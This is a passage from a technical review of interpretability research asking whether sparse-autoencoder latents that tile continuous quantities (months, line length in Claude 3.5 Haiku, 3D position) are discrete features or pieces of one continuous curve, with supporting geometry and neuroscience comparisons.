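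The discarded directions could distinguish the two explanations. If the month latents were twelve atoms with unrelated directions, they would form a loop that needs about twelve dimensions, but if they were tiles of a flat circle, their directions would all be close to one plane. Peng and colleagues compared directions in this way for the prefixes beginning with "a". The median cosine between the directions of different latents fell from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the one with 131,072, so closely related features can evidently have almost perpendicular directions. The same measurement on the month latents, in dictionaries of increasing size, would be much stronger evidence about the ring.

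### Position in a model of 3D shapes

In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) concluded that a model of 3D objects represents position, a continuous quantity, in discrete pieces. The model, Dora-VAE, compresses an object into 4,096 vectors of 64 numbers, each corresponding to one point on the object, and then rebuilds the object from them. The researchers trained an SAE with 512 latents on vectors from 53,000 objects, with an average of 8 latents active per vector. Most latents were active in stripes along a single axis, so each marked one or more regions, although in principle three latents could have given the position, one for each axis.

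To test whether the model used these latents, Miao and colleagues chose 16 of them for each object and subtracted each one's contribution in steps of 5%. Across 848,000 such removals, the error in the rebuilt object typically changed little at first, rose steeply over a short interval and then levelled off. This transition was sharper for removals that mattered more. Parts of objects disappeared and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding. When the researchers replaced one height latent with another, a cobblestone path moved upwards and kept its shape.

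These interventions are good evidence that the latents' directions encode position, but not that position comes in discrete states. A continuous code can also produce sudden jumps. Suppose a point lies at 10° on a circle of radius 1, and we gradually subtract the unit vector that points to 0°. After we subtract half of the vector, the angle is only 20°, and after 80% it is 43°. The last 20% moves it by another 52°, to 95°. Subtracting a tile also takes the activation off the circle, and what happens there may not show how the model treats ordinary positions. Dora-VAE's decoder could add to the effect because it outputs whether each location is occupied, a format that lends itself to parts appearing and vanishing. The stripes could partly come from the input, since the model receives coordinates through a positional encoding, which usually consists of sine waves of several frequencies.

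The study's repeatability results also count against a fixed set of discrete units. Miao and colleagues trained ten SAEs for each setting on different subsets of the data, aligned the dictionaries, and measured the average cosine between matched latents. This average fell from 0.42 with 256 latents to about 0.30 with 512 and 0.21 with 1,024. They suspect that there are many possible ways to tile position, and that narrower latents allow more of them. We would expect this result if position were continuous and the SAE determined where to divide it.

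### Neurons with one job

The belief that single units have single meanings has a long history in neuroscience. In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. He argued that each high-level neuron in the brain corresponds to a pattern about as complex as the meaning of a word, and that only a small fraction of these neurons are active at any moment. He took faster firing to mean greater certainty that the pattern is present, rather than a larger value of some quantity.

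The best-known support for this view came in 2005, when Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported cells in the human medial temporal lobe that each responded to a particular person across very different pictures. Researchers later called them "concept cells". The finding inspired a search for similar neurons in AI models, according to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*.

Supporters of the population doctrine, which takes the group of neurons as the basic unit, have two replies. The first is that a recording session samples few cells and perhaps a hundred pictures, so anyone who finds a cell for a given actress has almost certainly found one of many, and it may well respond to people whose pictures weren't shown. The "Jennifer Aniston" cell, for example, later turned out to respond to her co-star Lisa Kudrow as well. The second reply, which matters more for continuous features, is that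 a weak response from an orientation cell may come from a faint edge at the preferred angle or a clear edge at another angle, and distinguishing the two requires the responses of other cells. Barlow's interpretation of firing rate as certainty therefore works better for people and words than for angles.

In autumn 2026, researchers at AI companies revived the case for single neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's activations. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" for both. This agrees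 with Cammarata's rough estimate of 90%, which he notes depends on how much one counts weak activations and what one regards as a single thing.

None of this shows whether a neuron represents a whole feature or only part of a range. The clearest counterexample is in Cammarata's own earlier work, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), which studied ten of InceptionV1's curve-detecting neurons, all in one layer. Each has a bell-shaped tuning curve around its preferred orientation, and as the orientation changes, one stops firing and another starts. The researchers argued that these neurons have no important second function, and for one neuron they labelled more than 800 images by hand. The strongest activations came from well-formed curves at the preferred orientation, and weak ones often came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. So each neuron has a single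 function, which is to detect curves over part of the full range of orientations.

The usual ways of simplifying a neuron's responses could hide its tuning to a continuous quantity. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3%. In a neuron tuned to a continuous quantity, the strongest activations come from values near the peak. An analyst who looks only at those activations will see a detector and miss the gradual decline on either side, which helps to locate the value.

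Cammarata's observations about model size also fit tiling fairly well. He trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small network may have one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger one has neurons for specific cars. If neurons divide a continuous range in the same way, the number of pieces depends on the model's size, much as the number of tiles depends on the dictionary's size, except that the model itself divides the range.

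The number of active neurons is another reason not to equate one neuron with one value. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to prevent their prediction loss from rising more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Each of those neurons may still serve one function, but with so many active together, a quantity such as temperature could easily depend on a large group of them.

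### Where the predictions differ

Separately trained dictionaries should place narrow latents at the same values if the latents are atoms, but the boundaries should move from one dictionary to another if they are tiles. Peng and colleagues found matches between directions using a cosine threshold of 0.7, the same as Gerasimov and colleagues. Tiles with shifted boundaries also meet that threshold, so we can't use the matches to decide whether the latents are atoms or tiles.

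Their comparison of when latents are active is stricter. If latents are simply on or off, a tile that shrinks to half its width has a correlation of at most 0.71 with the original, just above their threshold of 0.7, and one that shrinks to a quarter has at most 0.5. By this measure, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents in the SAEs of size 4,096 persisted through every larger SAE, up to 32 times that size. It is hard to explain those latents as tiles that kept shrinking as the dictionary grew. But the percentages describe whole dictionaries, and the latents for dates or temperatures could be among the third or more that did not persist. A better test would compare the values at which matched latents are most active along one continuous quantity.

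The views also differ on whether neighbouring latents have separate effects. On a flat circle, adding the directions for 0° and 60° gives exactly the direction for 30°, so steering with those two latents together can replace steering with the one between them. Atoms with unrelated directions could not replace one another like this. The contrast would be less sharp for a curve that bends through many dimensions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. This shows that individual units can have useful effects, but a test of the views would have to compare neighbouring latents on one scale.

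Atoms need not be evenly spaced, so they may also leave some values without a latent of their own, and the same values should be missing from every dictionary. The curve neurons in InceptionV1 leave two large gaps among the orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained an SAE on their layer and used artificial curves to show that some of its latents fill those gaps. A neuron that responded to curves at two very different orientations split mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and one for both. The latent for both weakened as Gorton made the SAE sparser. The layer therefore had information about the missing orientations, spread over neurons that nobody had counted as simple curve detectors.

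A supporter of atoms can answer that Gorton found the missing atoms. That answer is reasonable if the list of atoms is finite. Weekdays can't test this because there is nothing between Monday and Tuesday, but a continuous variable such as hue or temperature could. If larger and larger dictionaries, with suitable sparsity, kept adding latents at new temperatures, it would be hard to argue that the model has a fixed set of temperature atoms.

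## The view that pieces and curve are two descriptions of one code

Two populations of neurons can have entirely different tuning curves and still arrange the values of a quantity in exactly the same shape. Kriegeskorte and Wei define that shape by the distances between the population's average responses to each pair of stimuli. A set of tuning curves determines all of these distances, because it gives the average response to every stimulus, but many different sets produce the same distances. If something similar holds for AI models, it may be a mistake to ask whether the pieces or the curve came first.

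### One circle, many sets of units

Take two units with responses cos θ and sin θ. Like the pair of motor cells with preferred directions of 0° and 90°, they jointly trace a circle, here of radius 1, and two stimuli that differ by an angle Δ lie 2 sin(Δ/2) apart. Rotating the axes by 45° gives a different pair of units:

u = (cos θ + sin θ)/√2 = cos(θ − 45°)

v = (sin θ − cos θ)/√2 = cos(θ − 135°)

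These units prefer 45° and 135°. The stimulus at 0° used to give the responses (1, 0) and now gives (0.71, −0.71). The stimulus at 60° used to give (0.5, 0.87) and now gives (0.97, 0.26). Both tuning curves have changed, but the responses to these two stimuli are still exactly 1 apart, and the distances between all other pairs of responses are also unchanged.

A rotation can even change the kind of tuning the units have. Suppose twelve units each respond at strength 1 to a different month and not at all to the others. Any two months are then √2 apart. A suitable rotation replaces these detectors with one unit that responds equally to all months and eleven whose responses rise and fall in waves, at one to six cycles a year. All the distances are still √2, so nobody could tell from them whether the code used narrow detectors or broad waves.

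Kriegeskorte and Wei assume that noise is equally strong in all directions and for all stimuli. The distances then determine the Fisher information and how well any readout can perform, provided that the readout has access to every unit and can rotate and shift the responses. They leave open whether the distances are all that matters for computation, and give four reasons why a brain might still favour one set of tuning curves. Firing rates have a floor and a ceiling, so a curve may fit the available range in one orientation but not in another. Spikes use energy. Some tuning may be easier to compute or learn; for example, a network trained to track an animal's head direction developed bell-shaped tuning curves. Finally, a neuron that receives input from only part of the population can use only the information in that part.

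The last reason is weaker for a language model's activations. Each attention head or layer of neurons begins by multiplying the whole activation by a matrix, so it can read any direction as easily as any other.

Applying the result to a dictionary takes some care because the strengths of latents are not coordinates in the way firing rates are. If twelve latents tile a circle and one is active at a time, the lists of strengths for any two tiles are √2 apart. On the circle, neighbouring tiles are 0.52 apart and opposite tiles are 2 apart. The latents' tuning curves therefore determine the curve's shape only when combined with the decoder directions. As with neurons, the curve's shape does not determine the tuning curves, since a circle is compatible with two latents, with twelve, or with twelve others shifted by 15°.

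### How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line

The most detailed evidence that both descriptions can be right comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Much of the text that language models learn from, such as source code, emails and court rulings, has lines of limited width. To predict a line break in such text, a model must determine how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word still fits. Its only input is a list of token numbers, which do not include the tokens' lengths.

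In the main example, the earlier lines suggest a limit of about 50 characters, and the last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long. Adding "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the text describes element 50 instead, adding "tin" brings the line only to 46, so the model should write it on the same line. To study the behaviour systematically, the researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the correct breaks with high probability at every width.

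They then searched for latents that depend on the number of characters since the last line break, using a dictionary of ten million latents from a crosscoder (a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once). Ten latents had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. Each covered its own range, neighbouring ranges overlapped, and for most counts two latents were active. The ranges were wider at higher counts. In animal brains, cells that respond to particular numbers of objects also have wider ranges for larger numbers, and animals distinguish small numbers more finely than large ones.

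To find the curve, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance among these averages. In those six dimensions the averages formed a twisting curve, which looked like a helix in the first three. The researchers then rebuilt the activations from the ten latents alone. The rebuilt activations followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

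A simpler analysis would have missed the curve. A linear readout of the count, which uses a single direction, reaches an R² of 0.985, and most researchers would take that score as a sign that the model stores the count along a straight line. The curve is itself imperfect evidence because it is made of averages. Readouts trained to predict the exact count for individual tokens had a typical error of about five characters, so single activations give the count less precisely than the curve might suggest.

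### Why the curve ripples

The curve bends unevenly. The average activation for a given count has a high cosine similarity with those for neighbouring counts and a negative one with those somewhat further away. The similarity becomes positive again for counts further still. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing" and explain it by a shortage of dimensions.

Suppose that nearby counts should have similar activations and distant counts unrelated ones. With 150 dimensions, this is easy to arrange. To see what happens with fewer, it helps to place the counts around a circle, although a real line has two ends. The ideal similarity between two points is then a narrow peak at zero separation and zero everywhere else. Such a peak is a sum of waves: a constant, a wave that goes through one cycle around the circle, one that goes through two, and so on. The constant takes up one dimension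 and each wave takes up two, one for a cosine and one for a sine. Five dimensions have room for the constant and the first two waves. If these have equal weight, two points separated by an angle φ have the similarity

s(φ) = (1 + 2 cos φ + 2 cos 2φ)/5

This is 1 at no separation and falls to 0 at 72°. It reaches its lowest value, −0.25, at about 104°, and rises to +0.2 on the far side of the circle. The waves that would have cancelled these errors did not fit. In space, the first wave carries the point around a circle once while the second moves it back and forth twice, so the path ripples.

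Gurnee and colleagues show that keeping the strongest waves gives the best possible approximation for a given number of dimensions. They also got ripples from a simulation that contains no waves, in which 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attract their six nearest neighbours on each side and repel all others. For the real curve, wave components explained at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. The researchers attribute part of the gap to the widening of the ranges, which a regular wave can't reproduce.

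Ripples can also come from how often words occur together. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the interval between them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that simple word embeddings, which learn only from such frequencies, therefore arrange the months along a curve that is a sum of waves. The paper also correctly predicts the shapes for months and years in larger language models. Its derivation assumes enough dimensions for all the waves, so a rippled curve alone is not evidence that a model had too few dimensions. But the theory doesn't directly explain the curve in Haiku, because the text never states how many characters a line contains so far.

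The decoder directions of the ten latents show the same ringing as the averages. This ringing can be described either as interference between the latents, caused by fitting ten directions into about six dimensions, or as a ripple in the curve, so it isn't evidence for one description over the other.

### How the model senses the end of a line

An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. It multiplies the current activation by one matrix and each earlier activation by another, and it attends most to the tokens for which the two results have the largest inner product. In Haiku, the activation at a line-break token represents the width of the line it ends, and the widths lie on a curve much like that of the counts. Before the head applies its matrices, the direction for a count is most similar to the direction for the same width, with a cosine of only about 0.25.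 Afterwards, the direction for each count aligns almost perfectly with the direction for a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

On a circle, the mechanism is easy to write down. Place count i at the angle iα and width k at the angle kα, and let the head rotate the counts forward by ε characters. The inner product is then

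cos((k − i − ε)α)

which is largest when exactly ε characters remain. With ε = 5, it peaks at character 45 of a 50-character line and at character 95 of a 100-character line, so one rotation works for every width. The rippled curve allows the same trick because it consists of waves. To move all the counts along by a fixed amount, the matrix turns the first wave's pair of dimensions by some angle, the second's by twice that angle, and so on. Most curves that ripple irregularly, such as those from the simulation, have no matrix that slides them along themselves.

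One head is not enough to tell all the remaining character counts apart. The first such head the researchers examined, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. Haiku combines about three heads in the same layer, each with a different offset. One head's output varies most at 0 to 10 and 15 to 20 remaining characters, another's at 10 to 20, and another's at 5 to 15. Each head's output is close to a straight line, but the sum of the outputs is a curve in two dimensions on which the remaining counts are evenly spaced.

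The same analysis explains why the model doesn't store the count along a single direction. If it did, a matrix could only scale the count, so the inner product would multiply count by line width. At character 45, the result would be 2,250 for a 50-character line and 4,500 for a 100-character line, although the second has far more room left. A single direction would also make positions hard to distinguish. To keep 150 positions equally far apart, the last vector would have to be about 150 times as long as the first, but the model rescales its activations at every layer, which would undo the difference. These arguments apply to this task, not to numbers in general. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B compares two written numbers mostly along straight directions, despite a curve in its activations.

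Late in the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary through the sum of their representations separates words that fit on the line from those that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a place where the line should break above one where it shouldn't 91% of the time.

### Interventions

To test whether Haiku uses the six-dimensional count subspace, Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the activations' components in that subspace at one early layer. As a control, they did the same with random subspaces of equal size. Removing the count subspace made Haiku much worse at predicting line breaks and had little effect on its other predictions.

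In a more precise experiment, the researchers changed the count itself. At the end of the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens in three neighbouring layers. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to control whether Haiku ended the line. They repeated both experiments on the two-dimensional curve for the characters remaining and got similar results.

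They also used the mechanism to predict a mistake by the model. Some of the heads that measure line length also attend to the string "@@", which marks a new starting point in lists of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one. Most of 180 other two-character strings had only a moderate effect, and the few that severely disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code.

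The experiments are strong evidence that the model uses the count, but they don't favour either the curve or the latents as a description, because they changed a subspace that contains both. Changing the count from 42 to 60 characters moves the activation along the curve, and it also turns some latents down and their neighbours up. To favour one description, a test would have to move the activation to a point that is meaningful under only one of them, such as the midpoint between the activations for two distant counts.

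### What each description contributed

The researchers first tried to understand the behaviour without a dictionary, by training readouts and swapping activations, but failed. They had not thought to separate line width from the current count, and they did not expect the width to be present only at line breaks. They had also designed their first readouts to find a single direction. They learned what to look for from the latents. In a graph of how latents affect one another, a latent for "the previous line was 40–60 characters long" was strongly linked to one for a current count of 35 to 50. Several count latents were often active together at different strengths, which made the researchers suspect a curve.

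Even then, the latents were hard to interpret. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and reading examples did not show how they differed. Their roles became clear only when the team plotted how strongly each one activated on text with known line widths.

Once Gurnee and colleagues had the curve, they could replace a long list of interactions between count latents and width latents with one rotation. The curve also led them to a correct prediction that the list had not suggested. After finding one head that rotates the counts, they expected to find others, because one head alone could not produce enough curvature. They conclude that a dictionary imposes a "complexity tax". It may describe the computation correctly, but in so many parts that the reader understands it "in a needlessly complicated way".

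The curve was comparatively easy to find because the researchers could count characters themselves, sort the activations by that count, average them and plot the result. This method only works for quantities that someone has already thought of, and even then it took the researchers a great deal of time. For the parts of the computation that deal with meaning, such as planning to write "aluminum", they relied on latents alone. The study therefore shows that the two descriptions agree in a case where both were available, and such cases may be unusual.

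### Whether the division is arbitrary

Kriegeskorte and Wei's result suggests that the ten latents are one of many equally good ways to divide the curve. The evidence from Haiku is less clear, because Gurnee and colleagues found latents with very similar ranges, including the gradual widening, in dictionaries of three sizes. They call the division "in some sense canonical". Michaud and colleagues worried that a growing dictionary may use more and more latents for ever finer pieces, and Gurnee and colleagues respond that this did not happen here.

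A supporter of discrete features could count this as evidence, because that view predicts the same units at the same values. Gurnee and colleagues suggest instead that the dictionaries agree because the start of the line gives them all the same starting point. A first tile at zero and a common rule for how quickly tiles widen would fix all the other boundaries, even if the code were perfectly continuous. Hue and time of year are circular and have no such starting point, so repeating the comparison on them would help test this explanation. The latents also depended on more than the count. Three of them covered counts of roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one was active at all line widths, another mainly on wide lines, and another mainly near the end of the line.

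The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues does not settle the matter either, because it applies only to features that combine freely, and latents for 20 characters are never active together with latents for 120.

Discrete pieces within the model itself further complicate the picture. Haiku builds the curve of counts from attention heads that each contribute a piece. In the first layer, each important head writes along a nearly straight line, and the curve appears only when their outputs are added. One of these heads attends to the previous line break for about the first four tokens of a line, while signaling a count of 5 to 20. Later in the line, it signals about 40, with a correction for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. These pieces do not come from a dictionary, but nobody has shown that the boundaries of the heads' ranges match those of the latents.

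### What a reader would conclude

Even if two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, people may draw different conclusions from them. Someone who reads about ten separate detectors for line position has no reason to expect a rotation, or to think that the model could distinguish 47 characters from 52. The labels on Goodfire's temperature latents raise the same problem. On this objection, the two descriptions are not equally good, because an explanation is meant to inform its reader.

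Gurnee and colleagues accept most of this. They claim that the two descriptions are equivalent in content, and they acknowledge that one is simpler. They argue that a correct description found automatically is already worth having, and that researchers can look for the simpler structure afterwards, as they themselves did.

That answer works only for readers who have the complete description. Apart from reconstruction error, the curve follows from all ten latents together with their strengths and decoder directions. It does not follow from ten labels, and labels are what most users of a dictionary see. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) illustrates the difference in publicly available models. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, public SAEs contained latents with hill-shaped tuning curves whose peaks covered almost the whole range from 0 to 149 characters. The space spanned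 by the selected latents contained nearly all of the curve of average activations. Yet the automatic labels often sounded plausible while missing that the latents track position. (The test used only the latents' directions, so it does not show that their strengths would rebuild the curve as they did in Haiku.)

A steering experiment shows the risk of treating one piece of a code as the whole. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* (2026) reproduces a Goodfire study in which Llama 3.2 1B reads a long series of random numbers and estimates their mean and spread. The estimates of the mean lie on a curve, but they can also be described by a family of readout directions that changes smoothly from one value to the next. Pushing the activation in a straight line from one mean to another also changed the model's estimate of the spread. Following the curve changed the estimated mean and left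 the spread almost unchanged. Following the whole family of directions had the same effect over a substantial range.

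## Whether sparsity alone cuts a continuous feature into pieces

Even if the curve and the narrow latents describe the same code, we still need to explain why dictionaries so often contain the latents and not the curve. Shi and colleagues point out that when a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones, the change may reflect the model's structure or may only reduce the dictionary's training loss. We can calculate how much the loss falls for a bare circle that doesn't come from a model. If splitting that circle into pieces reduces the loss, then finding narrow latents is weak evidence that the model contains narrow units.

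### Cutting up a circle by hand

Take a circle of radius 1 around the origin and n latents whose directions point at it at even intervals. Strengths can't be negative, so an exact reconstruction of a point between two neighbouring directions needs both latents. With twelve latents, the point at 20° is 0.35 times the direction at 0° plus 0.68 times the direction at 30°, and the strengths add up to 1.03. The L1 penalty grows with this sum. Its average over the circle is

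(n/π) tan(π/n)

The sum can never be below 1, because every direction has length 1 and the point lies at distance 1 from the origin.

A TopK rule limits the number of active latents instead. If only one latent may be active, the best choice is the nearest one, with a strength of cos φ, where φ is the angle between it and the point. The squared error is then sin² φ, and its average is

1/2 − (n/4π) sin(2π/n)

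| Latents | Mean L1 cost, exact reconstruction | Mean squared error, one active | Mean squared error, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.182 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.006 | 0 |

These figures come from plane geometry, not a published study. They do not account for shrinkage, where an L1 penalty makes a trained SAE's strengths too small to reconstruct its input exactly.

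Both an L1 penalty and a limit of one active latent therefore favor cutting the circle into pieces. The gain under L1 is small, however. With a penalty weight of 0.1, going from four latents to 24 reduces the loss by only 0.027, or less than 3% of the circle's squared length. Going from four to eight yields 80% of the possible gain beyond four. The capture solution with two latents and a constant offset does worse than any of these, with a mean L1 norm of 2.

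If two latents can be active at once, four latents reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, and cutting it more finely gains nothing. So a TopK SAE has a reason to tile the circle only if other features leave too few active latents for it. Whether they do depends partly on the tiling itself. Allowing a second active latent lowers the average error by 0.182 when the circle has four latents but by only 0.006 when it has 24, so once the tiles are narrow, training can use the second latent for another feature. This calculation agrees with Bhalla and colleagues' finding that SAEs with very few active latents shattered artificial shapes.

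### How many latents one feature can absorb

Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs with an L1 penalty on a bare circle and confirmed that adding latents lowers the loss slightly, until it levels off after a few dozen. They then asked how a large dictionary would divide its latents among many features.

Their model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. Each feature's contribution to the total loss is then its frequency multiplied by the loss that remains with the latents it has. Training divides N latents among the features to minimize the sum of these contributions. A feature that is either on or off needs one latent, so if all features are of this kind, N latents represent the N most common ones. A continuous feature can keep using more latents to reduce its remaining loss.

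Two exponents determine the outcome. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), so a large α means that features quickly become rare. (This α has nothing to do with the weight of the L1 penalty.) The loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β, so a small β means that extra latents bring small gains for a very long time. At the optimum, the last latent on each feature must reduce the total loss by the same amount, and from this it follows that

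nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, most of the latents go to a few common features, and the number found grows only as N^(1/γ). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary 100 times larger finds only about 25 times as many features.

A single continuous feature is enough to cause the problem. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature continuous, with β far below α, and all the others on or off, with α = 0.5. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, so about 97% of the latents went to the continuous one. A calculation with β = 0.05 agrees with this result. The last of 100 million latents on the continuous feature reduces its loss by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the feature ranked three-millionth occurs about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ times as often as the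 most common one. A new latent therefore reduces the total loss by about the same amount whether it goes to the continuous feature or to a new one.

A circle can't take up latents on this scale. With n latents, both the L1 penalty above its minimum and the error with one active latent approach π²/(3n²) as n grows, so doubling the number of latents removes three quarters of what remains, which corresponds to β = 2. On a surface with D intrinsic dimensions, the spacing between latents shrinks only as n^(−1/D), which suggests a β of about 2/D. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, between 100 and 10,000 latents. If real features behave like these shapes, an SAE might cut dates or temperatures into a few dozen pieces without using up the dictionary, and only surfaces of many dimensions could take up millions of latents.

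Nobody knows the value of α for a real model. Michaud and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often the latents in two Gemma Scope SAEs are active. But they measured slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 for frequency against rank, and under their own formula that slope equals −(1+α), which would make α negative. The estimate therefore looks doubtful, even if each latent corresponds to a feature.

### When the radius varies

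This assumes that the points lie at a fixed distance from the centre. In a real model the distance could vary, for instance if one text is more strongly about Monday than another. When Michaud and colleagues repeated their experiment with points at distances between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling. The loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle, which is enough for one latent in each direction along every dimension. They call this arguably their most important observation, because an earlier study found such variation in a real model. If such variation is typical, continuous features may be no obstacle to larger dictionaries.

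The shape of the encoder is a likely explanation. Hindupur and colleagues show that each latent of a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary. On a circle of radius 1, a boundary at distance 0.9 from the centre cuts off an arc extending 26° to either side of the latent's direction. On a circle of radius 2, the same boundary cuts off 63° to either side, and on any circle of radius less than 0.9 it cuts off nothing. Only a boundary through the centre cuts off the same angle at every radius, and the latent is then active over half the circle. If every boundary passes through the centre, exact reconstruction requires a mean L1 norm of at least 4/π (about 1.273) per unit of radius, however many latents there are. Four latents are enough to reach this minimum, so adding more doesn't reduce the L1 norm further.

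This explanation does not extend to TopK SAEs. Hindupur and colleagues show that TopK SAEs select latents by angle, which does not depend on a point's distance from the centre. A TopK SAE that can use only one active latent for a circle could therefore still reduce its error by tiling the circle. Michaud and colleagues ran their toy experiments only on ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, so their reassuring result may not hold for the TopK designs that many researchers now use.

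Hindupur and colleagues treat the shape of these regions as an assumption about the model. A ReLU or JumpReLU SAE can give a concept its own latent only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. A TopK SAE requires concepts to differ in angle and, because k is fixed, to have similar numbers of dimensions. In one experiment, they placed five clusters of points, with 6 to 126 intrinsic dimensions, in a 128-dimensional space. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, while the other designs adjusted the number of active latents to the cluster.

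Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE called SpaDE, in which a latent's strength depends on how close the activation is to a learned point. SpaDE separated clusters that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs mixed, and it also tiled the clusters that parts of speech form in a small language model. So weakening an SAE's assumption that boundaries are flat does not necessarily reduce tiling. The researchers warn that SpaDE's latents can become too specialized if the sparsity is too strong. Their experiments used clusters rather than curves, so they are good evidence that an SAE's design affects how it divides the data, but only indirect evidence about how SAEs divide continuous features such as temperature or dates.

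Michaud and colleagues also looked for very fine tiling in real dictionaries, which would make neighbouring latents almost parallel. They found few such latents in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined, none of those neighbours was active on any of 250 million tokens. In InceptionV1, a larger share of latents had a near-parallel neighbour. These could be duplicates, since two copies of a latent at half strength have the same L1 penalty as one at full strength. The test would miss moderate tiling, because twelve tiles on a flat circle have neighbouring cosines of only 0.87, and it takes 26 tiles to exceed 0.97. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether continuous features use up the latents of real SAEs.

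### Tiling without a sparsity penalty

A network can also arrive at tiles without any penalty on activity. In 2018 Anirvan Sengupta and colleagues analysed a model of a brain circuit that learns to give similar outputs to similar inputs. Pehlevan and Chklovskii (2019), in *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms*, explain the result. For every pair of inputs x and x′ with outputs y and y′, the training objective contains the term

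(c − x·x′)(y·y′)

Here c is a fixed similarity threshold. The network minimizes the sum of these terms, with outputs that can't be negative or have a length above 1. If two inputs are more similar than c, the first bracket is negative, so their outputs should point the same way. If they are less similar, y·y′ should be as small as possible. For non-negative outputs the minimum is zero, which means that no neuron responds to both inputs. Each neuron must therefore respond only to inputs that are similar to one another.

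On a circle, as the number of neurons grows without limit, the best solution is a set of overlapping bumps, each a cosine cut off at some distance from its peak. Sengupta and colleagues derived similar solutions for a sphere and for the set of all rotations in three dimensions. In simulations, *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) found such bumps on rings in a newer network that learns from one input at a time. *A Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Manifolds* (2019) reports that when the inputs lie on two separate spiral arcs, the bumps overlap along each arc but never across the gap.

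Much of the effect comes from forbidding negative outputs. Pehlevan and Chklovskii describe a closely related objective that allows negative outputs, and its best solution is the same as that of principal component analysis, up to a rotation. For a circle, that solution is two broad waves instead of many bumps. SAE latents can't be negative either, so some of their narrowness may have the same cause. But the theorem is about a network that preserves similarities, whereas an SAE minimizes reconstruction error. The theorem also applies at least as well to a model's own neurons, many of which pass through a ReLU. If a model benefits from keeping similar inputs together, its neurons may tile a continuous quantity before anyone trains an SAE, as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 do. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect tiling in general, but it doesn't show whether the SAE or the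 model produces it.

Research on signal recovery explains another common observation, that one value of a quantity often activates two neighbouring latents. The usual method for locating a few point sources from a blurred measurement sets up a grid of candidate positions and applies an L1 penalty to select a few of them. Duval and Peyré (2015) proved in *Sparse Spikes Deconvolution on Thin Grids* that on a fine grid, under certain conditions, this method returns two neighbouring positions for each true source, even when the noise is arbitrarily small and the source lies exactly on a grid point. Neither using a finer grid nor letting each candidate shift slightly within its own cell prevents this.

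If an SAE tiles a continuous feature, its latents resemble such a grid, and two active neighbours are not evidence that the model represents two things. Most line positions in Claude 3.5 Haiku activated two latents, which may be an example. The comparison is limited because an SAE learns its grid and uses a quick encoder instead of solving the L1 problem for each input. The theorem also concerns how many candidates are active at once, not how many latents the dictionary contains.

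### What retraining should change

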